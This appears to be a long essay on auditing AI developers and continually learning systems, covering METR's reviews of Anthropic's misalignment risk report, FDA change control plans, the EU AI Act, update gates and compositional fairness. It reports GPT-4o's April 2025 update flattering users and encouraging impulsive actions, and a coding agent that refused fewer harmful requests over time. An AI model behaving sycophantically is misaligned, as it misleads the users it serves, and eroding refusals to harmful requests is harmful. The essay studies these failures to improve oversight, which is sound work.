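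### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of whether auditing a developer reveals more than auditing its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR conducted this review under older terms. It relied only on the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

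Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, but only as a best guess, which they based mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had included in the internal version but withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

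The withheld examples support the case for auditing the developer. The monitoring is not part of the model or of any product that customers use, and someone who had read only the public report would have overestimated it. But METR accepted the conclusion because of a fact about the models, and that reason will no longer hold if models become more capable. The argument will then have to rest on the safeguards and training in which METR had less confidence. An audit of the developer therefore still needs a good audit of the model, and METR's agreement in October is weak evidence about later models.

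In November METR published a finding that could not have come from testing a single model. It had been given much greater access than in October to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

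This mattered because Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It also found that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

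Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic redacted nothing in October, when METR had seen only a report. METR learned more from deeper access, but the public had to take more of its conclusions on trust.

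### Paperwork, friendship and fees

Critics worry that process audits only certify paperwork. A company can have a risk policy, a safety committee and minutes of its meetings, and still release a dangerous model. For example, an organisation can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for having a suitable management system, but certification does not show that any particular model is safe. Brundage and colleagues themselves fear that audits of AI developers could become a checkbox exercise.

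The remedy is to check the evidence behind the documents. METR (2026) did so in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. An auditor who only confirmed that Anthropic had written a risk report and surveyed people would have missed these problems.

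Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra therefore considers talk of "auditing" premature and thinks the evidence must be public before anyone can develop proper standards.

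For loss of control, this is largely right. METR's reviews are expert judgements about an argument, since there is no agreed standard to judge it against. But an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported incidents on time and limited access to its weights. Audits of these matters could begin now, while researchers work on loss of control. The audits would need a clear label, because the public might otherwise take a good result on security and record-keeping to mean that the models are safe.

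The auditor's independence is another concern. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

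METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to the company, but it is not conclusive, because METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in May, October and November. The models may have been too weak to be dangerous, or a less friendly reviewer might have disagreed. Nobody can tell which from METR's reviews alone, and that is a good reason to let a second, unconnected evaluator see the same evidence.

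The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom public regulators station inside large banks, but those regulators can order a bank to change what it does. METR can only publish, and it is inside Anthropic because Anthropic chose to let it in.

Money creates a similar problem in ordinary audits, where the company picks and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable opinion. They also call for waiting periods before people move between a developer and its auditor, in either direction, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. OpenAI's rules for its four assessors include conflict disclosures and waiting periods.

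Brundage and colleagues would add a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit American listed companies. Those companies still pay their auditors, but an auditor who is too lenient with a client now risks trouble with the board. This approach seems more realistic for AI than waiting for an entirely neutral source of funding.

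### What laws and pledges require

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Because the law makes the developer the object of the audit, an auditor does not have to start over each time the company releases a model.

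A bill can specify what to audit without setting a demanding standard. SB 315 resembles California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their own safety frameworks. If an auditor measures a company against a framework the company wrote, a good result means that the company kept its promises, though they may have been too weak. That is still worth knowing, because companies can currently describe their safety practices with little fear that anyone will check.

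A voluntary American agreement has an earlier deadline but less detail about what to audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The accord they had signed with the White House in September set no dates. By the same December date, they are also to form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

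The order of the deadlines is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to decide on the standards for its controls. There is also no deadline for finishing the audit. The commitment to "hire an external auditor" doesn't specify what the auditor should examine, so one company could ask for a review of a single model, and another for an examination of its security, testing and management. For Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, it isn't obvious what the auditor should examine first.

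Companies may also disagree about what counts as an audit. As Anthropic describes it, the September accord called for partnerships with "independent external auditors or evaluators", a looser phrase than the one in the December commitments. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as a way of fulfilling the accord. A six-week study of a company's alignment tests is useful, but calling it an audit of the company would overstate its scope.

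### When the parts belong to different firms

Auditing a developer is easiest when one company trains the model, runs the product and collects the feedback, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. For many AI products, several companies divide this work. For example, an employer might buy a hiring tool from a supplier that built it on another company's model. The model's developer has the weights and the training data, although a contractor may have managed the people who rated the answers. The supplier has the tool's instructions and filters, and only the employer knows whom it hired. An auditor who examined only the developer could miss that the supplier's instructions cause the tool to mark down older applicants.

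Developers that publish their weights know even less about how their models are used. Anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. These users can examine the weights, but they can't inspect the training data or the human feedback unless the developer publishes those as well.

Contracts can give an auditor some access to another company, as government tenders in New South Wales now do, but a small employer has much less power over a large supplier than a government has. Developers must share information under the EU's AI Act that helps a supplier understand the model, but this does not let the supplier's auditor into the developer's offices to check whether it is true.

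In the EU, public authorities have the best chance of seeing all the parts. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can supervise both a general-purpose model and a product built on it if the same company made them. If different companies made them, a national authority investigating a high-risk product can ask the AI Office for help when it can't get the information it needs about the model. But the authority must first suspect that the model is part of the problem, and a hiring tool's list of rejected applicants, for example, does not show whether the developer, the supplier or the employer caused the fault.

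## The case for auditing the rules by which a system changes

An AI agent that learns on the job may be a slightly different system after every task. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that do office work, programming and research. It describes two interacting loops. In one, the agent carries out its work, and in the other, it uses the experience to improve while people still rely on it. If an auditor certifies such an agent on Monday, that version may be out of use by Friday.

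Some advocates would therefore audit the rule that decides which changes a system may undergo. An auditor can examine the rule once, and the developer can apply it to every proposed change, however often the changes come. The argument works like a proof by induction:

```
1. The first version meets the standard.
2. The rule lets through only changes that keep the system within the standard.
3. So every later version meets the standard.
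```

Such a rule could have helped with Shao and colleagues' coding agent, which refused far fewer harmful requests once it used strategies stored from its own work. If the rule had required testing refusals before the agent could use new strategies, the test would almost certainly have caught the decline. The argument is valid, but its second premise is hard to satisfy, because any real rule relies on tests that are sometimes wrong, allows small losses and covers only some kinds of harm.

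### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves rules of this kind for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without asking again. The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025) divides a plan for an AI device into three parts.

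The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that the description include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. The tests compare the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a change fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. An auditor should examine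 these retests closely, since each one gives a bad change another chance to pass.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also considers how one change affects another and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them.

The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer would need new permission to offer this as a feature, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

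A real example is Fibresolve, software for diagnosing the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis without an invasive procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before release, the manufacturer also had to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one in any patient subgroup assessed.

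Some plans allow broader changes. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that Beacon Biosignals, whose software identifies stages of sleep from brain recordings, is allowed to change the model, the check on signal quality and how the software prepares the signal. Under a plan this broad, patients' safety depends more on the tests than on the list of permitted changes.

Fibresolve is a "locked" device, so it changes only when the manufacturer releases an update. It is good evidence that a regulator can approve changes in advance, but weaker evidence that this would work for a system that learns continuously. The FDA, which calls this an evolving area, is willing to consider plans that let software update itself, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how much the software may change.

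The manufacturer also does most of the enforcing. The FDA examines the plan, but it does not intend to review the changes again when the manufacturer makes them. The plan is still more credible than a voluntary promise, because selling a device that departs from it is generally unlawful and the FDA can ask a court to stop the sales. Manufacturers also generally need new permission to change the plan, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its own safety policy.

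### Continued learning under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and many medical devices. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Many providers may carry out this assessment themselves. A later "substantial modification" legally makes the system a new one, which needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

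As an exception, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. Such a system could therefore learn from its users for years without a new assessment, as long as it stays within the limits in the original assessment.

Article 15 of the Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, a hiring tool that learns from the careers of the people it selected gets no data on how well the rejected applicants would have done. If it wrongly marks down older applicants, few of them will be hired, and the tool will get little data that could correct the error. The Act requires suitable measures against such feedback loops but gives no test for finding them.

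CERRE shows how hard it is to define which changes count as planned. In one of its examples, a shop's personnel department retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and the tool's accuracy shifts between demographic groups. In another, the department lowers the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Whether either change is substantial depends partly on what the provider foresaw, so providers have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. An auditor has to resist this, because a plan that broad places almost no limits on how the system can change.

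CERRE would like official lists of changes that do and do not count. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject. General-purpose chatbots are also difficult because most never had a conformity assessment to compare a later version with.

These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that, according to the law firm Cooley, came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that high-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption gives a provider a reason to delay a major change even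 when it would make the system safer.

### Reward Reports

The American and European rules both work best for a product with a narrow purpose. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for learning systems in general. The document centres on what a system learns to pursue, and the developer revises it for as long as the system is in use.

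| Section | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| System details | who runs the system, and the dates during which a reward signal is in use |
| Optimization intent | the goal, the measures in the reward signal, other measures that people watch, and known ways to game the reward |
| Institutional interface | whose interests the system affects, and how people can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | how the reward is calculated, where the data come from, and how often the developer retrains the system |
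| Evaluation | the results of tests, and how well they predict behaviour in use |
| System maintenance | when to revise the report, what would force an earlier revision, and a log of changes |

The developer sets a schedule for revisions and names events that would require one sooner, such as a safety measure leaving its permitted range or an affected group using its right to demand an audit. Each entry in the log explains what changed, why, and what the developer has learned since the previous report.

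Developers already publish model cards, short documents that describe a trained model and its test results. Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card with each version would not be enough. A series of cards would show that a model had changed, but not why its designers chose a method of learning, what they expected from it or what evidence would have changed their minds.

"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" applies its documentation format to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve from users' feedback. The resulting report, written with the chatbot's designers, raised questions that the existing model cards had left open, including how often Meta would retrain the model, what output would make Meta take it offline and who could veto its release. These questions are useful to an auditor because a developer that has not decided when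 it would withdraw a system has no rule to audit on that point.

A companion paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), suggests that courts and regulators could use the reports to decide who was responsible for a harm. For instance, a developer that had listed a way to game the reward and done nothing about it could hardly call the resulting harm unforeseeable.

A Reward Report cannot stop a bad update by itself. It might have shortened OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins, since it would have listed the reward signal for the Nerdy personality and when OpenAI introduced it, but nobody writing the report would have predicted goblins. The report's main advantage over a test is that it covers effects outside the system, which Gilbert and colleagues call exogenous feedback. For example, people may change how they write or search because of a chatbot, and no test run on the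 day of an update would reveal this.

### An update gate, step by step

An update gate is a procedure that decides whether a proposed change may take effect. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) describes one for robots that learn tasks one after another and may forget old ones. In the paper's example, a new version must succeed at least five percentage points more often than the current one on the newest task. On each older task, it may do at most five points worse than a stored reference version.

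```
1. Produce several candidate updates and choose one, using development data.
2. Commit to that candidate, the tasks, the reference versions,
   the number of tests and the permitted chance of error.
3. If there is not enough money or time for a required test, DEFER.
   Otherwise draw fresh tests and run the old and new versions on each.
4. If the new version clearly meets every requirement, ACCEPT.
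   If it clearly fails any requirement, REJECT.
   If the results are unclear, DEFER.
5. After accepting, store the new version as the reference for the new task.
   Replace an older reference only if the new version is clearly no worse.
6. Record the evidence, and never use these tests for a decision again.
```

"Clearly" here means that the gate calculates a range that very probably contains the true difference between the two versions, and accepts only if the bottom of that range meets the requirement.

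If a developer tries 50 candidates on the same tests and picks the one with the highest score, the winner is probably both good and lucky, so its score will be too high. Committing to a candidate before drawing fresh tests to score it removes this bias. Reusing those tests later would bring the bias back, because the developer would gradually learn which changes score well on them. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

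Deferring an update keeps the old version in use. This is cautious when the update is meant to add a skill, but not when it repairs a security hole.

### The arithmetic of repeated approval

A gate that is right nearly every time can still fail in the long run. Suppose that each harmful update has a 1% chance of passing and that a developer proposes 100 of them, with independent tests each time. The chance that at least one passes is

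```
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

or about 63%. An auditor who approved the gate because it catches 99% of harmful updates would probably have approved a system that ends up with one.

One remedy is an error budget. The developer limits the total chance of approving a harmful update and divides that limit equally among all the updates. If the limit is 5% and there are 100 updates, each harmful update may have at most a 0.05% chance of passing. The total can't exceed 5% even if the mistakes are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

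A stricter gate needs more test data. Suppose a gate accepts an update only if it passes every test, and a harmful update fails at least 5% of the time. The probability that the harmful update passes *n* tests is then at most 0.95^*n*. Getting this below 1% takes 90 tests, while getting it below 0.05% takes 149. For 100 updates, the developer needs 14,900 fresh tests instead of 9,000, which is about two-thirds more data for a gate that is 20 times as strict.

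Requiring more tests also rejects more good updates. An update that fails only one test in 200 has a 64% chance of passing all 90 tests, but a 47% chance of passing all 149.

An equal division also requires the developer to know how many updates there will be, which is impossible for a system that learns indefinitely. Ma and Wu therefore give each attempt *t* a smaller share of the total budget δ than the one before:

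```
α(t) = 6δ / (π² t²),   so that   α(1) + α(2) + α(3) + … = δ
```

If the total is 5%, the first attempt gets about 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The sum never exceeds 5%, however long the system runs. Rejected and deferred attempts also use up their shares, so a developer can't keep resubmitting a bad update until it passes by chance.

The amount of data this takes depends heavily on the statistical method. Ma and Wu consider a first update with three requirements that leaves an old skill completely unchanged. A standard method based on Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each comparison ends in a gain, a loss or no difference. It needs 4,229 paired tests to confirm that the skill has not dropped by more than five points. Another method counts how often the two versions get different results. Since they never do in this case, 117 pairs are enough. By the same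 formula, the hundredth update would need 297 pairs, so the shrinking budget is manageable. The larger burden is that every old skill needs its own tests, and a system that keeps learning has more old skills to test at each update.

### When a strict gate blocks good updates

Ma and Wu ran both gates in a simulation in which a robot learned to push objects that move more or less easily. The 32 runs produced 256 proposed updates, and in 233 cases at least one available candidate met every requirement. The Hoeffding gate accepted no updates, even with 20,000 trials per update. The gate that counts differences accepted 81 with 2,000 trials per update and 229 with 20,000. Neither gate accepted an update that broke the requirements, but the Hoeffding gate avoided doing so only by rejecting every update. A developer could report its perfect safety record to an auditor without mentioning that the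 system had stopped learning.

The better gate also had a drawback. When its decisions affected what the robot learned next, with 2,000 trials per update, the robot finished with a success rate of 59.6%, compared with 31.4% for a robot that never updated. A robot with no gate reached 100% and forgot nothing, because it practised old tasks along with new ones. Another robot without a gate trained only on the newest task and finished at 28.1%, having lost an average of 79.9 points on earlier tasks.

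These results suggest that auditors should count the good updates a gate blocks as well as the bad ones it admits. They do not show that good training makes gates unnecessary, since an auditor can't know in advance which kind of learner a developer has built. The simulation was very simple, and Ma and Wu deliberately included candidate updates that left old skills untouched. A large neural network would probably change more of its behaviour with each update and need many more tests.

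### Harms that pass the gate

A gate catches only the harms it tests for. Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults that Claude Code users complained about, so a gate built from the same evaluations would probably have let the changes through. Cursor, which checks new versions of its coding model before release, has the same problem. Fibresolve's tests were easier to design because the software answers one medical question, so its designers could list the ways it might be wrong. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose chatbot. The model that gave misaligned answers about fishing trips, for example, would have passed almost any test that did not mention fish.

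Fresh tests do not help if they repeat the same error. In a second experiment, Ma and Wu had a program search for the best action in an inaccurate simulation. After 256 attempts, the chosen action succeeded about 41 percentage points more often in the simulation than in reality. Drawing new simulated tests for every attempt made no meaningful difference, because all the tests shared the simulation's error. A developer who tests a chatbot's updates on simulated users takes a similar risk. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did much better than real ones.

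Small permitted losses can also add up. Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time and the gate allows each new version to be up to five percentage points worse than the last. Sixteen updates that each lowered its success rate by four points would all pass, and together they would bring it down to 26%.

Comparing each version with the original would stop this decline only if the original was good. Ma and Wu give the example of a skill that starts at 30%, rises to 90% and then falls to 26%. The final version is within five points of the first, although the system has lost nearly everything it learned. The FDA's comparison with both the original and the latest version would catch that sudden fall. But it could miss the same fall spread over sixteen steps of four points each, if the manufacturer's plan allowed a loss of five points in each comparison.

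Ma and Wu's fifth step is meant to prevent this. A version becomes the new reference once tests have shown that it is at least as good as the stored one, so the reference never gets worse. If the version at 90% had become the reference, a drop to 86% would still be within the limit, but a further drop to 82% would not. The protection covers only improvements that the tests were large enough to confirm, and it ends for any skill whose reference the developer deletes to reduce testing. It also assumes that the tasks stay the same. If a hospital begins to treat sicker patients, the old tests no longer match its work, and the developer needs new requirements and a way to notice the shift between updates.

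American law also limits drift from one generation of medical devices to the next. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a version since changed under the plan. Otherwise, each generation could start from the unreviewed changes to the one before.

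A gate can also approve an update that improves one system but harms another that depends on it. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The maker of the first system retrains it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and its estimates for elderly people become more accurate. But the second system's maker had set the alarms to suit the old estimates, so they may now miss patients who are getting worse. The update would pass every test in the first system's plan, and the second system would not be tested because it had not been updated.

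## Do separate checks of the parts add up to a check of the whole?

In CERRE's hospital example, each of two AI systems could pass all its maker's tests, yet together they could miss patients who were getting worse. Advocates of component audits don't have to deny that parts affect one another. They need only claim that an auditor who knows what each part does can work out what the whole will do, much as an engineer can add up the weights of an aircraft's parts. Advocates of joint audits reply that the parts of an AI system do not combine so predictably. The two sides disagree about the size of what statisticians call an interaction:

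```
interaction = effect of both changes together
              − (effect of the first alone + effect of the second alone)
```

Suppose a new system prompt raises a chatbot's error rate by one percentage point and a new memory raises it by two. If both together raise it by three points, the interaction is zero and separate audits were enough. If they raise it by ten, seven of those points come from the combination, and auditors who test each part alone would miss them.

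### Two fair tools and an unfair result

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved that a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair on its own. For example, an employer might use two hiring tools that each pass 50% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, and interview anyone who passes at least one. If the tools decide independently for group A but pass the same people in group B, perhaps because both rely on the same line of the résumé, then 75% of applicants from group A get an interview, compared with 50% from group B.

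```
group A:  1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75% get an interview
group B:                    50% get an interview
```

An auditor who checked either tool alone would find equal pass rates for both groups. But group B gets interviews at two-thirds of group A's rate, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the employer instead requires applicants to pass both tools, 25% of group A and 50% of group B get through, so the same tools now favour group B.

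Separate audits of two tools don't show how often the tools agree. If an auditor knows only that each tool passes half of a group of applicants, the share that passes at least one could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Running the same applicants through both tools would easily reveal the exact share, but the auditor of one tool may have no access to the other.

Decisions that are each fair can produce an unfair result together, even when they are made independently. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of passing. In the other group, half the people have a 50% chance and half are certain to pass, so the average is also 75%. After two independent attempts, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second have passed at least once. Dwork and Ilvento treat this as something of a technicality, because the second attempt brought individuals' chances closer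 together while moving the group averages apart. Whether the system became less fair depends on whether fairness is measured between groups or between individuals.

Their advertising example is harder to dismiss. An employer bids equally to show a job advertisement to qualified men and women, while a seller of household goods bids more for women, especially new mothers. The seller outbids the employer for many of the women's slots, so women see fewer job advertisements than men. The employer can respond by bidding more for women until they see as many as men, but the extra advertisements go to women without young children. New mothers still see fewer, and an auditor who compares only men with women will find nothing wrong. The employer may not be allowed to collect data on who is a parent.

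A designer can also combine parts that look unfair into a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of the parts alone cannot reliably show whether the whole system is fair.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) measured how often real models agree on whom to reject. They had ten openly available language models choose between two invented applicants at a time, across 76 occupations, and ran each version of a pair 20 times. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model had independently rejected half the applicants, about 1% would have been excluded. The base models excluded 5.6%, and the finished versions, which had further training, excluded 17.3%.

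Employers would want much of this agreement, because the finished models were better at choosing applicants whose skills matched the job. But they excluded 20.1% of applicants aged 45 or over and 14.5% of those aged 35 or under. Audits of single models would have found the age bias, since all ten finished models had some, but not how many people nearly every model rejects. The experiment used fairly small models and short profiles rather than full résumés, so the percentages may not apply to the tools employers use.

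Safety also depends on whether models make the same mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to. Suppose a company runs two filters that each miss 10% of dangerous requests. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same requests. Auditing each filter separately would find a 10% miss rate in both cases.

### When fair parts do make a fair whole

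*Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence for component audits, from a study of a large commercial recommender system at Google. The system ranks items by combining a prediction of whether a user will click with two predictions of whether the user will be satisfied. To test its fairness, the researchers took pairs of items from two groups, where a user had clicked one item and not the other, and checked how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. It did so 74.1% of the time when the clicked item came from one group, but only 58.6% when it came from the other.

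They then altered the recorded predictions to simulate what would happen if engineers made each prediction fair by itself:

| Predictions made fair | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5 |
| Clicks | 9.4 |
| First satisfaction measure | 7.4 |
| Second satisfaction measure | 12.1 |
| All three, each separately | 2.2 |

When the researchers retrained the real predictors, repairing any one of them left a gap of 6.7 to 8.8 points. Repairing all three separately left a gap of 1.3 points, about six-sevenths smaller than the original. A team responsible for one predictor could therefore do useful work without knowing much about the others.

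This worked partly because the predictions in that system tended to rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues also built artificial datasets with two scores and measured the gap on a scale from 0 to 1. When the scores were independent, repairing both reduced the gap from 0.53 to 0.04. When high values of one score went with low values of the other in one group, the same repair reduced it only from 0.54 to 0.25. On that second dataset, a cruder repair left a gap of 0.23 or 0.15 when applied to one score, depending on which score was repaired, but 0.39 when applied to both. Someone who checked the scores separately would have expected repairing both to work best.

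The simulation needs no retraining, so auditors can use it to find out easily whether separate repairs will work. But it needs the recorded predictions of every part, so it is a modest kind of joint audit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT by testing many small adjustments separately, combining them into one candidate, and testing that candidate before release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one candidate for GPT-4o included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

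The candidate did well in most of OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions and cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' doubts and released the update.

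The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

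Changes that are harmless alone could cause harm together. Suppose training favours whichever answer has the higher total score, and an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one. Two changes each add 0.6 points to the flattering answer's score. After either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, but after both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. The effects on the score simply add up, but the behaviour switches only once they total more than 1 point. An auditor who tested each change separately and looked only at behaviour would see no harm from either, but could have predicted the switch by measuring how much each change reduced the honest answer's lead.

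The update is weaker evidence for joint audits than it appears, because OpenAI did test the combined model but did not measure sycophancy. Its account also includes no measurements of sycophancy with each change alone, so readers can't tell whether the changes interacted or each added a little. If each added a little, component audits with a good test for sycophancy might have been enough.

A joint audit could have measured sycophancy in eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three changes. That would probably have caught the problem and shown which changes caused it. The auditor could also have asked how much influence the main reward signal would keep once OpenAI added another.

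But a joint audit would have repeated the mistake of OpenAI's trial if it had judged the versions by users' ratings, because users may reward flattery. Short test conversations might also have missed effects that develop as ChatGPT's memory of a person grows, or that occur mainly in people in distress. The company could still have overruled the auditor, as it overruled its own testers.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. It also planned to let some users try updates early and to improve its offline tests and trials. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, but it said it would now explain even small updates and their known limitations. Most of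 these promises concern what OpenAI looks for and whom it listens to, and none commits it to testing the changes in different combinations.

### Faults that build up between companies

OpenAI controlled every part of that update, but many products combine parts from several companies. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" for the way effects build up as one part passes its output to the next. They imagine a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies all of this as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a response suitable for a crisis, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file.

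The language model did what it was asked to do, so an audit of the model would find nothing wrong. An auditor who tested the finished chatbot might notice that it overreacts, but not that the database and the classifier together cause this. Neumann and Singh think that current audits mostly examine either the model or the finished product and miss what happens between them. This problem resembles the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues warn about, except that here each company may see only its own part. AI agents make it harder because they can choose their tools while they work, so the auditor may not know beforehand which parts will interact.

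Neumann and Singh accept that some parts remain separate enough to audit alone. They ran no experiments, so their chatbot example shows how a cascade could happen but not how often cascades occur.

Few auditors have looked. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing, which they had gathered by November 2024, and found 58 that made the integration of a system's parts central to the audit. Their review, published in August 2026, describes three places where auditors look for such problems:

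- between parts of one system, for example where patient records enter a diagnostic model and a formatting error could change its output
- between a system and its surroundings, for example where doctors decide what to do with its recommendations
- between several AI systems, for example where one model summarises patient records and another uses the summaries to predict risk

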